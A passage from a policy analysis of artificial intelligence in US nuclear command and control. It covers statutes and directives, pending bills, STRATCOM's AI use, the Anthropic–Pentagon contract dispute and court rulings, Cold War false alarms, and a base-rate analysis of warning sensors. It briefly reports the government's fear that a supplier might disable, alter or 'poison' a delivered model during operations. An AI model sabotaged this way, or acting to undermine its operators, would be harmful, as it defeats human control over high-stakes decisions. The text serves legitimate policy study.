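- through the validation of communications from command authorities, meaning the checks that show an order is genuine;
- through the requirement that people take "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions.

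The section uses "should", where a binding rule would use "shall" or "may not". It sets no penalty, restricts no spending, assigns no office to check compliance, and requires no report. An official who disregarded it would be acting against declared national policy and might face embarrassment at a hearing, but would not be breaking any enforceable prohibition in the section.

The section also protects human action more narrowly than the 2022 promise. It covers the execution of the president's decisions, but not the warnings, assessments and options that lead to them. A model could generate both the warning of an attack and the recommended response, and the process would still comply with the section if people carried out the president's order.

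Even Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode might fit the wording if missile crews still had to turn their keys, because they would be taking positive human action to execute a choice the president had made in advance. The 2022 promise would rule this out, because a machine alone would have supplied the information for the launch.

The advocacy group Encode, in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, claims more for the section. Encode helped develop the provision and credits Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs with championing it in Congress. It calls the section the first American policy on AI in nuclear command and says that final authorisation will remain under human control. The posture review had set such a policy two years earlier. Encode's narrower statement, that no law governed the subject until then, better describes what changed,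 because later presidents can drop a posture review but cannot repeal a statute.

Markey and Lieu, with Representatives Don Beyer and Ken Buck, had introduced a stronger bill in April 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on the use of autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control to launch nuclear weapons or to select or engage targets for them.

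Unlike a statement of policy, a spending ban is enforceable under the Antideficiency Act. Officials who spend money that Congress has forbidden them to spend can be disciplined, and prosecuted if they do so knowingly and willfully. Auditors can also look for the payments. The bill, which Congress never passed, had its own gaps, since it dealt with autonomous weapons and would not have covered most software that only advises people. But it would have covered the selection of targets, which section 1638 does not, and given investigators a clear violation to find.

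### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's more detailed rule for autonomous weapons in general, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, was last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, although the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

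The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A machine that chose targets and launched missiles by itself would appear to meet that definition. Software that interprets satellite data or ranks responses for the president would not, because a person makes the choice afterwards. The directive therefore applies least to the most likely uses of AI in NC3.

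That could change, because Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive's definition should include the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the Pentagon adopted this view, some nuclear warning and planning tools might need the same senior review as an armed drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours smaller changes to the existing terms. For NC3, the scope of the definition matters more than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would give inspectors little to measure even if it applied.

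Congress requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons under section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act, according to ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI legislation. The reports will show little about nuclear command as long as its software falls outside the definition of a weapon.

### The bills for fiscal 2026 and 2027

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 deals with AI mainly through general measures. The Institute for Law & AI highlights a committee on the long-term future of AI, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, none of which is specific to nuclear command.

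Congress has bound the Pentagon more firmly on the number of land-based intercontinental missiles than on human control over launching them. Since fiscal 2017 it has prohibited the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 of these missiles. The same 2026 act moved that minimum into the permanent U.S. Code, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains.

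The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to close that gap in its bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The bill would categorically prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The prohibition follows a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft.

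The ban belongs to a broader framework that would mostly encourage military AI. The text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) pairs wider use of autonomy with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". It would require the secretary to ensure that personnel exercise human judgment and consistently monitor autonomous weapons. The committee's version adds means of stopping a system, records of how it selected targets, and a central repository of failures and near misses. It assigns testing to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

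For nuclear weapons, the Senate wording improves on section 1638 because it forbids something outright and applies to the decision itself. It would therefore be hard to reconcile with a machine that authorises a response on a dead president's behalf. But it would still allow AI to supply nearly everything the president bases the decision on. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban.

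The House committee's bill, approved on 5 June, is less demanding: it would require the Pentagon to update its directive but leave most of the detail to the department. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that the bill would also reduce the frequency of a report to Congress on the nuclear enterprise, including its command and control systems, from every two years to every four. Commercial AI models have changed so quickly that a four-year report could miss an entire generation of software. Liang considered the Senate framework's prospects in the full Congress uncertain.

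| Rule or bill | Part of the process it covers | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 posture review | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Policy promise | Repeated, in different words, in May 2026 |
| 2024 framework | The same | Order to agencies | Withdrawn in June 2026 |
| Section 1638 | Weapon functions, checks on orders, execution | Policy statement in law, with "should" | In force |
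| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that select and engage targets | Binding in the Pentagon, with waivers | Revision ordered in June 2026 |
| Markey–Lieu bill | Launch and targeting | Ban on spending | Not enacted |
| Senate bill for fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Prohibition | Approved in committee, June 2026 |

### What STRATCOM does with AI

STRATCOM's public statements have moved from plans to present use. In October 2024 Cotton said that his command was developing "human-led decision support tools" with AI, but insisted that AI must never make the decisions. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he said a month later that if a president asked for a particular course of action, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also wanted help with intelligence products and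 with tracking the status of his forces. He promised that STRATCOM would never have a machine like the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which controls American missiles and almost starts a war.

In March 2026 his successor, Correll, described AI and machine learning as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". He said they made it possible to analyze and interpret vast data streams, and he linked this to a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes both commanders.

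It is unclear from Correll's sentence which data streams he meant. STRATCOM has many duties besides deciding how to answer an attack, and a model that processes maintenance logs would fit his description as well as one that interprets missile warnings. But the word "integral" suggests that removing the software would disrupt the command's work. That is a stronger claim than Cotton had made a year earlier, when he spoke of bridging a gap before nuclear systems could adopt AI.

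Air Force and Space Force officers have been more specific about how they would like to use AI. At a 2025 conference that TWZ covered, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said he wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the forces. He said an operator could not tell which of many signal routes an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict equipment failures and plan upgrades.

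Neuman's idea does not necessarily conflict with section 1638, because choosing a route for a message is different from checking that the message is genuine. But software that could delay or misdirect a launch order would affect the "always" half of always/never, and an attacker who manipulated it might stop a valid order from arriving.

The officers differed in how they described the human role. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Neuman described a smaller role in communications, where the person in the loop would mainly make sure that the transmitted data were right. TWZ summarised the officials' view as requiring people "in or at least on the loop", which is looser than the official promise.

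Kimball fears that faster processing will leave people less able to oversee both the decisions and the plans behind them. Cotton's example supports the concern about plans, because staff who once spent hours building a plan would also have had time to find its flaws. But a president who receives options within minutes has more time to think, provided that nobody uses the saved hours to demand a faster answer.

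Purchasing has continued outside STRATCOM. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced plans in September 2026 for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find links that analysts might miss. The tool would help identify missile threats, which brings it close to strategic warning, even if the Pentagon does not count it as part of NC3. In *When the world's at stake*, a June 2026 War on the Rocks interview, the analysts Michael Depp and Paul Scharre say the Pentagon's main interest in AI is in planning, intelligence, operations and office work. They also mention work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity.

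### Is there any detailed guidance?

The Federation of American Scientists reported in June 2025 that there was "no existing government guidance to manage or constrain" the integration of AI into NC3. The report summarised an unclassified workshop held that February with 30 specialists, including some from the executive branch and Congress.

Taken literally, the statement was wrong when it appeared. The posture review, section 1638 and the 2024 framework all constrained the use of AI in some way, and the framework was still in force. Surety rules also applied to software connected to weapons, whether or not it used AI.

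Elsewhere the same report claims, more carefully, that there was no known agreed guidance or set of metrics for assessing proposals to add AI, and no way to compare AI with other methods of giving a president more time, such as changes in doctrine. This claim holds up much better. None of the public rules specifies how often a warning model may be wrong, what evidence an operator must see beside its output, how to test it against an attack that has never happened, or which official should reject a model that fails.

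The gap in public guidance has widened since then, because the 2024 framework's testing and risk requirements are gone. The June 2026 memorandum ordered replacements. It gave a committee on national security systems and the White House budget office 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems, which include military command and control. It gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so detailed rules for nuclear command may exist without the public seeing them.

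Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could use a published list of acceptable failures to work out how to cause one. Secrecy about who is responsible for what is harder to justify, because the Pentagon could name the office that approves a machine-learning model for missile warning without revealing how the model works.

### Who can change the rules

Pentagon staff drafted the 2022 promise, White House officials wrote the presidential memoranda, and legislators wrote section 1638 with help from an advocacy group. A president can drop the promise by issuing a new statement and replace a memorandum by signing another. Biden's memorandum lasted less than 20 months. The defense secretary can rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons, and Trump has told him to revisit it every year. Section 1638 is the only one of these rules that can't be removed without Congress, and its wording is the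 least demanding.

The executive branch can also act before Congress does. When the Pentagon planned a new Autonomous Warfare Command in late 2026, officials wrote that the defense secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress did not pass legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's stated mission concerns drones and other unmanned systems, but a similar approach in nuclear command would let software enter service years before Congress agreed on a limit.

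In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A supplier that agrees leaves any limits to the law, which makes weak statutes matter more. The current law on nuclear command is weak because it mostly states what "should" happen instead of requiring it.

According to official accounts, people still assess the warning and authorise the response. The president would be responsible for the order, but responsibility for any false information that led to it would be spread among the command that requested the software, the service that bought it, the contractor that built it and the officials who approved it. The June memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting free speech and privacy when they use AI, but it does not make anyone in particular accountable for a mistaken nuclear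 warning.

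## What AI companies can refuse

In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to demand "any lawful use" of its suppliers' models. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, was already refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute that followed is the best public evidence of whether a company's terms can limit what a military does with AI. One of the arguments that worsened it was about a hypothetical missile attack on the United States, though the dispute itself was not about launching nuclear weapons.

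### From contract talks to an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but it always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work with these limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

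In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

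Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

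### The hypothetical missile attack

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its rule on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and the company's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that officials should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that all of the company's draft contracts had allowed missile defense.

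Other accounts differ in the details. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) describes an intercontinental missile and places the meeting in January. SecurityWeek reported that Michael later spoke of having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. In a court declaration, he dated the conversation to 4 December and said that the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic "in real time" for an exception to one of the company's limits.

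Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic could have exempted missile defense in its drafts while Amodei suggested handling other exceptions by phone. Only the participants know what he said, and each side had a reason to remember it in its own favour.

The scenario also involved shooting missiles down, which is much easier to justify automating than retaliation. An interceptor fired at a false target is usually wasted, although it can kill, as when one shot down a British aircraft in Iraq in 2003. A nuclear missile fired in response to the same false target could start a war. Anthropic's willingness to let Claude automate missile defense is therefore weak evidence of what the company would accept in nuclear command.

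### The blacklist and the courts

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

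Within days of the order, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models. The agency oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories but not the command network.

The Pentagon's formal letter arrived on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The next day, Amodei (2026) announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic would sue. The company filed in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different supply chain laws.

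In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and misused a law written to deal with sabotage by adversaries. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment for such measures to the under secretary for intelligence.

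In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company submitted evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivering it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. Anthropic can only supply a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use. Government lawyers then argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

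The federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's concern on 25 September in a 2–1 decision under the other law, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and distrust of the supplier might be reason enough (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

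The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. Lin ruled against the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request.

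### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on the day of Trump's order. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says it has a red line against directing autonomous weapons, but the contract wording it published is more conditional. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but it may not let them direct autonomous weapons on their own if a law, a regulation or "Department policy requires human control". The same condition applies to "other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker".

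The second clause is the important one for nuclear weapons. It should stop an OpenAI model from making a launch decision as long as Pentagon policy keeps a human in the loop, which a defense official said in February it still did. The clause would not prevent the model from assessing an attack or recommending a response, because a person would make the decision.

OpenAI says its contract would still hold the Pentagon to the laws and policies of early 2026 even if they later changed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues instead that "lawful" means lawful at the time of use, and that OpenAI would have needed an explicit clause to freeze the rules. One precedent it cites is a 1911 case in which a couple lost their lifetime railway passes because Congress had since banned free travel.

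The railway case is an imperfect precedent because it concerned a new law that prohibited what a contract had promised. Here the worry is that the government will relax its rules, and the railway case would not stop the Pentagon from promising to do less than the law allows. But the published clause does not make that promise. It refers to whatever policy "requires", and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Howard and Versweyveld that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants. Trump has since ordered a revision of the autonomous weapons directive that the contract cites.

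Google's agreement followed in April and allows "any lawful government purpose". According to a sentence quoted by The Next Web, the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Like section 1638, this sentence uses "should", and it does not define "appropriate". An anonymous source quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* said Google has no veto over how the government uses its models.

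| | Anthropic's former terms | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited for lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety controls | Limited monitoring, with no power to intervene | OpenAI runs them | Google reportedly adjusts them at the government's request |
| Company's view of military use | No direct view | Own monitoring software and cleared staff | Not public |

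On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The eight were SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

### What a usage policy can do

The California court called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon had broken the policy, Anthropic could not have seen the violation directly or switched the model off. It could have ended the relationship, but the copies it had already delivered would have kept working until the Pentagon removed them.

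An AI company may not sell its model to the military directly, and if it has to ask afterward how the model was used in an operation, it cannot enforce its limits during that operation. The US military got access to Claude partly through Palantir, a data company that builds software for it. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played in the raid. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon, though Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

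Companies can also train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud with its own monitoring software, which it says lets it check that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the contract does not provide. Keeping models in the cloud is a better safeguard for drones than for nuclear command, because planners and warning officers work in buildings with network connections.

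Stronger technical limits on use also make a supplier harder for a military to trust. Software that a company can block from outside might fail during an attack, which would violate the "always" half of always/never, the requirement that nuclear weapons always work when ordered. Without the ability to block its software, the company has to rely on the customer's good faith to respect the limits. For NC3, officials would probably insist on running a fixed model on their own machines, which gives the supplier the least influence.

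A company's policy also covers only its own products. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with suppliers that accepted broader terms, and it can build its own models or hire defense contractors to build them. The missile-tracking software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force would be subject to Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms only if it used their models.

Refusal still has some effect. It made the Pentagon spend months on a transition, and the lawsuits revealed contract terms and emails that would otherwise have stayed private. If every capable supplier refused the same use, the delay could last much longer. But the government might then try to compel one of them, and experts disagree about whether the Defense Production Act would allow it.

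### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance and simply wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes. Officials also objected to negotiating exceptions with a supplier. One told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

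This argument is especially strong in nuclear command, where a commander must know in advance whether the equipment will work. It would apply equally to a company whose politics the administration liked. A limit set by a company that seems wise today could change with a new chief executive or a large investor, and the public would have no say.

Anthropic bases its case partly on knowledge of its product. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from understanding how the models behave and fail. He also publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. A manufacturer that has not tested a component for a dangerous use can reasonably decline to sell it for that use. But this argument weakens as models become more reliable, and it does not explain the surveillance limit, which Anthropic based largely on its view of civil liberties.

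The two positions conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. The government can decide how to fight without forcing a particular company to sell, and a company that declines a sale isn't necessarily claiming control over military operations. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the solution was to cancel the contract. Lin likewise accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. The positions do conflict when a company has no competitors, because its refusal then amounts to a veto. Anthropic had no such veto, because eight other suppliers had signed up by May.

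Neither argument is a good reason to settle the matter in private negotiations. Congress could pass a rule that binds the Pentagon whichever supplier it uses, and voters could hold legislators accountable for it. But in late April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Congress was far from passing such limits. The Senate committee's nuclear ban in June is one attempt to set them.

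### Commercial models in nuclear command

It is not publicly known whether any commercial language model is part of NC3 proper. STRATCOM calls AI "integral" to its mission but does not name the models. The May agreements cover classified networks and are meant partly to help with military decisions, but they do not show which commands use which model. In July, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public anything about how it used these tools.

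The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* uses contracting records and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering systems meant to predict missile launches and prevent them. Such systems could use commercial language models, specialised software from defense contractors, or both. Neither the clauses OpenAI published nor the sentence quoted from Google's contract mentions nuclear weapons, and the rest of Google's contract is classified. A company might not know that its model had summarised the intelligence behind a nuclear warning.

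### The four questions applied to supplier contracts

Company and Pentagon negotiators write these rules together, and the public sees only the parts that one side releases or a court discloses. If a clause depends on Pentagon policy, the Pentagon can loosen it by changing that policy. It can also switch suppliers. A company can seek stricter terms at the next negotiation, but it has little control over a model it has already delivered.

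OpenAI's published terms allow its model to do everything short of deciding to launch. If the model's advice contributed to a mistaken launch, OpenAI could say that the government had tested the model and chosen how to use it, and officials could blame a model whose workings they could not inspect. The only remedy OpenAI mentions for a breach of the terms is ending the contract.

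## Does a human in the loop prevent mistakes?

Nearly every official rule on AI in nuclear command relies on a person to make the final decision. Examples include the American promise of 2022 and the clause in OpenAI's contract on decisions that need human approval. These rules assume that the person will notice when a machine is wrong. A Soviet officer did so in 1983, in the best-known case of a person overruling a nuclear warning system. But people have also acted on false information from machines. Whether they catch an error depends largely on having enough time and some evidence from another source.

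### The false alarm at Serpukhov-15

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow, reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile. The data came from the Oko early-warning satellites. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Air Defence Forces, was the officer on duty, and his job was to notify his superiors of any attack. The computers later reported four more missiles.

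The alarm came during a tense month. On 1 September the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet leaders also suspected that the United States was preparing a surprise attack.

Petrov judged that the alarm was false. His training taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles at once, so five made little sense. The satellite system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had detected nothing after several minutes, though this was weak evidence at first because they could not see beyond the horizon. He had no direct way to check his judgment, but no missiles arrived. Accounts differ on whether he reported a malfunction to his superiors or told them nothing.

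Investigators later found that the system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches, because the sunlight had lined up with the satellites' orbits in a rare way. Engineers corrected the fault by checking the data against data from a satellite in a different kind of orbit.

Petrov's treatment gave other officers little reason to follow his example. His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not recording the incident in the duty log. He received no reward because, by his own account, that would have meant punishing the influential scientists responsible for the faulty system.

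Whether Petrov saved the world, as people often say, depends on how Soviet leaders would have responded to the warning, and accounts of their strategy conflict. Some say that a reported attack required an immediate nuclear counterattack. Podvig says leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, so the alarm alone would probably not have started a war. Bruce Blair described the Soviet system that autumn as very nervous, prone to mistakes and ready to retaliate very quickly. A confirmed warning would have reached leaders who already expected an attack.

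Petrov's reasoning could also have failed in a real attack. A decapitation strike might begin with only a few missiles aimed at command posts, and an officer who expected hundreds would dismiss the warning.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and called off the alert within minutes.

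On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD's sensors showed nothing. The communications link constantly carried test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty chip had turned some of the zeros into twos. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

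In both American cases the sensors worked properly, and the errors arose in the computers that handled their data. Officers could find the errors because they could bypass those computers and check with the sensor stations.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate sensor will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The following example shows why, using invented numbers because the true error rates are secret and nobody knows the true chance of an attack.

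- A real attack begins on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years.
- The sensor reports 99 percent of real attacks.
- The sensor gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000, or about once every three years.

Suppose a sensor is right on 99.9 percent of days, and real attacks occur on ten days in a million. Over a million days, the sensor would detect almost all ten attacks but also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

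The general rule is a multiplication:

odds of an attack after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The fraction here is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. But the odds started at about 1 to 100,000, so they rise only to about 1 to 100.

A second sensor whose errors are independent of the first's multiplies the odds again. The table compares ways of improving the system over the same million days. With two sensors, an alarm counts only if both report an attack.

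| Arrangement | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| One sensor that detects 99.9% of attacks | 10.0 | 1,000 | 1% |
| One sensor with half as many false alarms | 9.9 | 500 | 2% |
| Two equally good, independent sensors | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| The first sensor and a much poorer independent one (90% detection, false alarm one day in 100) | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |

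A single sensor would need a thousandfold reduction in false alarms to match two independent ones. Adding a second sensor, even one with ten times as many false alarms, helps far more than halving the first one's errors. This is why American warning officers want both infrared and radar evidence before they report the highest confidence.

But when both sensors must agree, two equally good ones miss about 2 percent of real attacks instead of 1 percent, and the pair with the poorer sensor misses 11 percent. A planner worried about the "always" half of always/never might therefore accept an alarm from either sensor, which would roughly double the number of false alarms.

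The calculation also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, and that chance rises in a crisis. If it is one in 1,000 on a particular day, a single alarm from the first sensor is about as likely to be real as false. An officer who thought war was near in September 1983 could reasonably have taken the alarm on Petrov's screen more seriously than an officer in a quiet year, but neither could have calculated the correct chance of an attack before the alarm.

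### When two sensors make the same mistake

Two sensors help this much only if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the two good sensors in the example share software with a fault that sometimes makes both report an attack, and that this fault causes 1 percent of each sensor's false alarms. The number of joint false alarms in a million days then rises from one to about 11, and the chance that a joint alarm is real falls from 91 to 47 percent. If the fault causes 10 percent of each sensor's false alarms, that chance falls to about 9 percent.

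The 1979 false alarm was an extreme case of errors with a shared cause. Several command centers saw the same apparent attack because they were all looking at the same false data, so their agreement was no further evidence that the attack was real.

AI could create shared causes of error that are harder to find. If one model combines the satellite and radar data, an error in the model affects the whole assessment. Separate models can also fail together if developers train them on the same simulated attacks, which they probably would because no real attack data exist. If a language model summarises both sources for a commander, the commander may not be able to tell how many independent observations support the summary.

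Likewise, an officer who sees only the machine's conclusion and approves it adds almost no independent evidence. Petrov knew things the computers did not take into account, such as how a first strike would probably look and how new the satellites were. The American officers could telephone the sensor stations. A rule that only requires a person to approve each step would not guarantee that the person has such knowledge or can contact the stations.

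### The case for better warning

AI could reduce false alarms, and some former officials who support human control think nuclear warning systems need it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy at the State Department and the White House, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to help greatly with early warning and detection, but wants only the president to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

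Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council who appears in the same discussion, argues that faster detection and analysis could give a president a few more minutes to consider waiting out an attack instead of firing at once. Vaddi also thinks that accidents and false alarms like those of the Cold War are much less likely now because the United States has improved its equipment and safety culture. But he warns that AI could introduce new ways for the system to fail.

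Agahi describes two uses of AI that would address known causes of false alarms. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles. It could also monitor the sensors for unusual readings that point to a broken part. The second use is especially promising because it looks for faults rather than missiles, so its errors are less likely to coincide with the missile detector's. Such a program might have immediately flagged the changing missile counts of 1980.

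It is less clear that AI would have prevented the 1983 alarm. The alignment of sunlight, clouds and satellites was rare, and a model's training data might not have included one like it. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. Engineers could measure a model's false alarms over years of peace and still not know how often it would fail in a crisis.

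The time savings also have a limit, because software cannot make ground radars detect a missile any earlier. AI could shorten the analysis before and after that detection and help officers dismiss a false alarm sooner. These advantages are smallest when a commander decides that the software has made it unnecessary to check its output against other sources.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

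Automation bias takes two forms. People may act on a false output, or they may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. How often studies find this bias depends heavily on who the participants are and what they have at stake.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments in which people worked with AI advice. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace who judged matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used specialists doing tasks that resembled their real work. Some studies of specialists on realistic tasks also found the bias, but it was much weaker. Marketplace workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they may have accepted the AI's answers to save effort.

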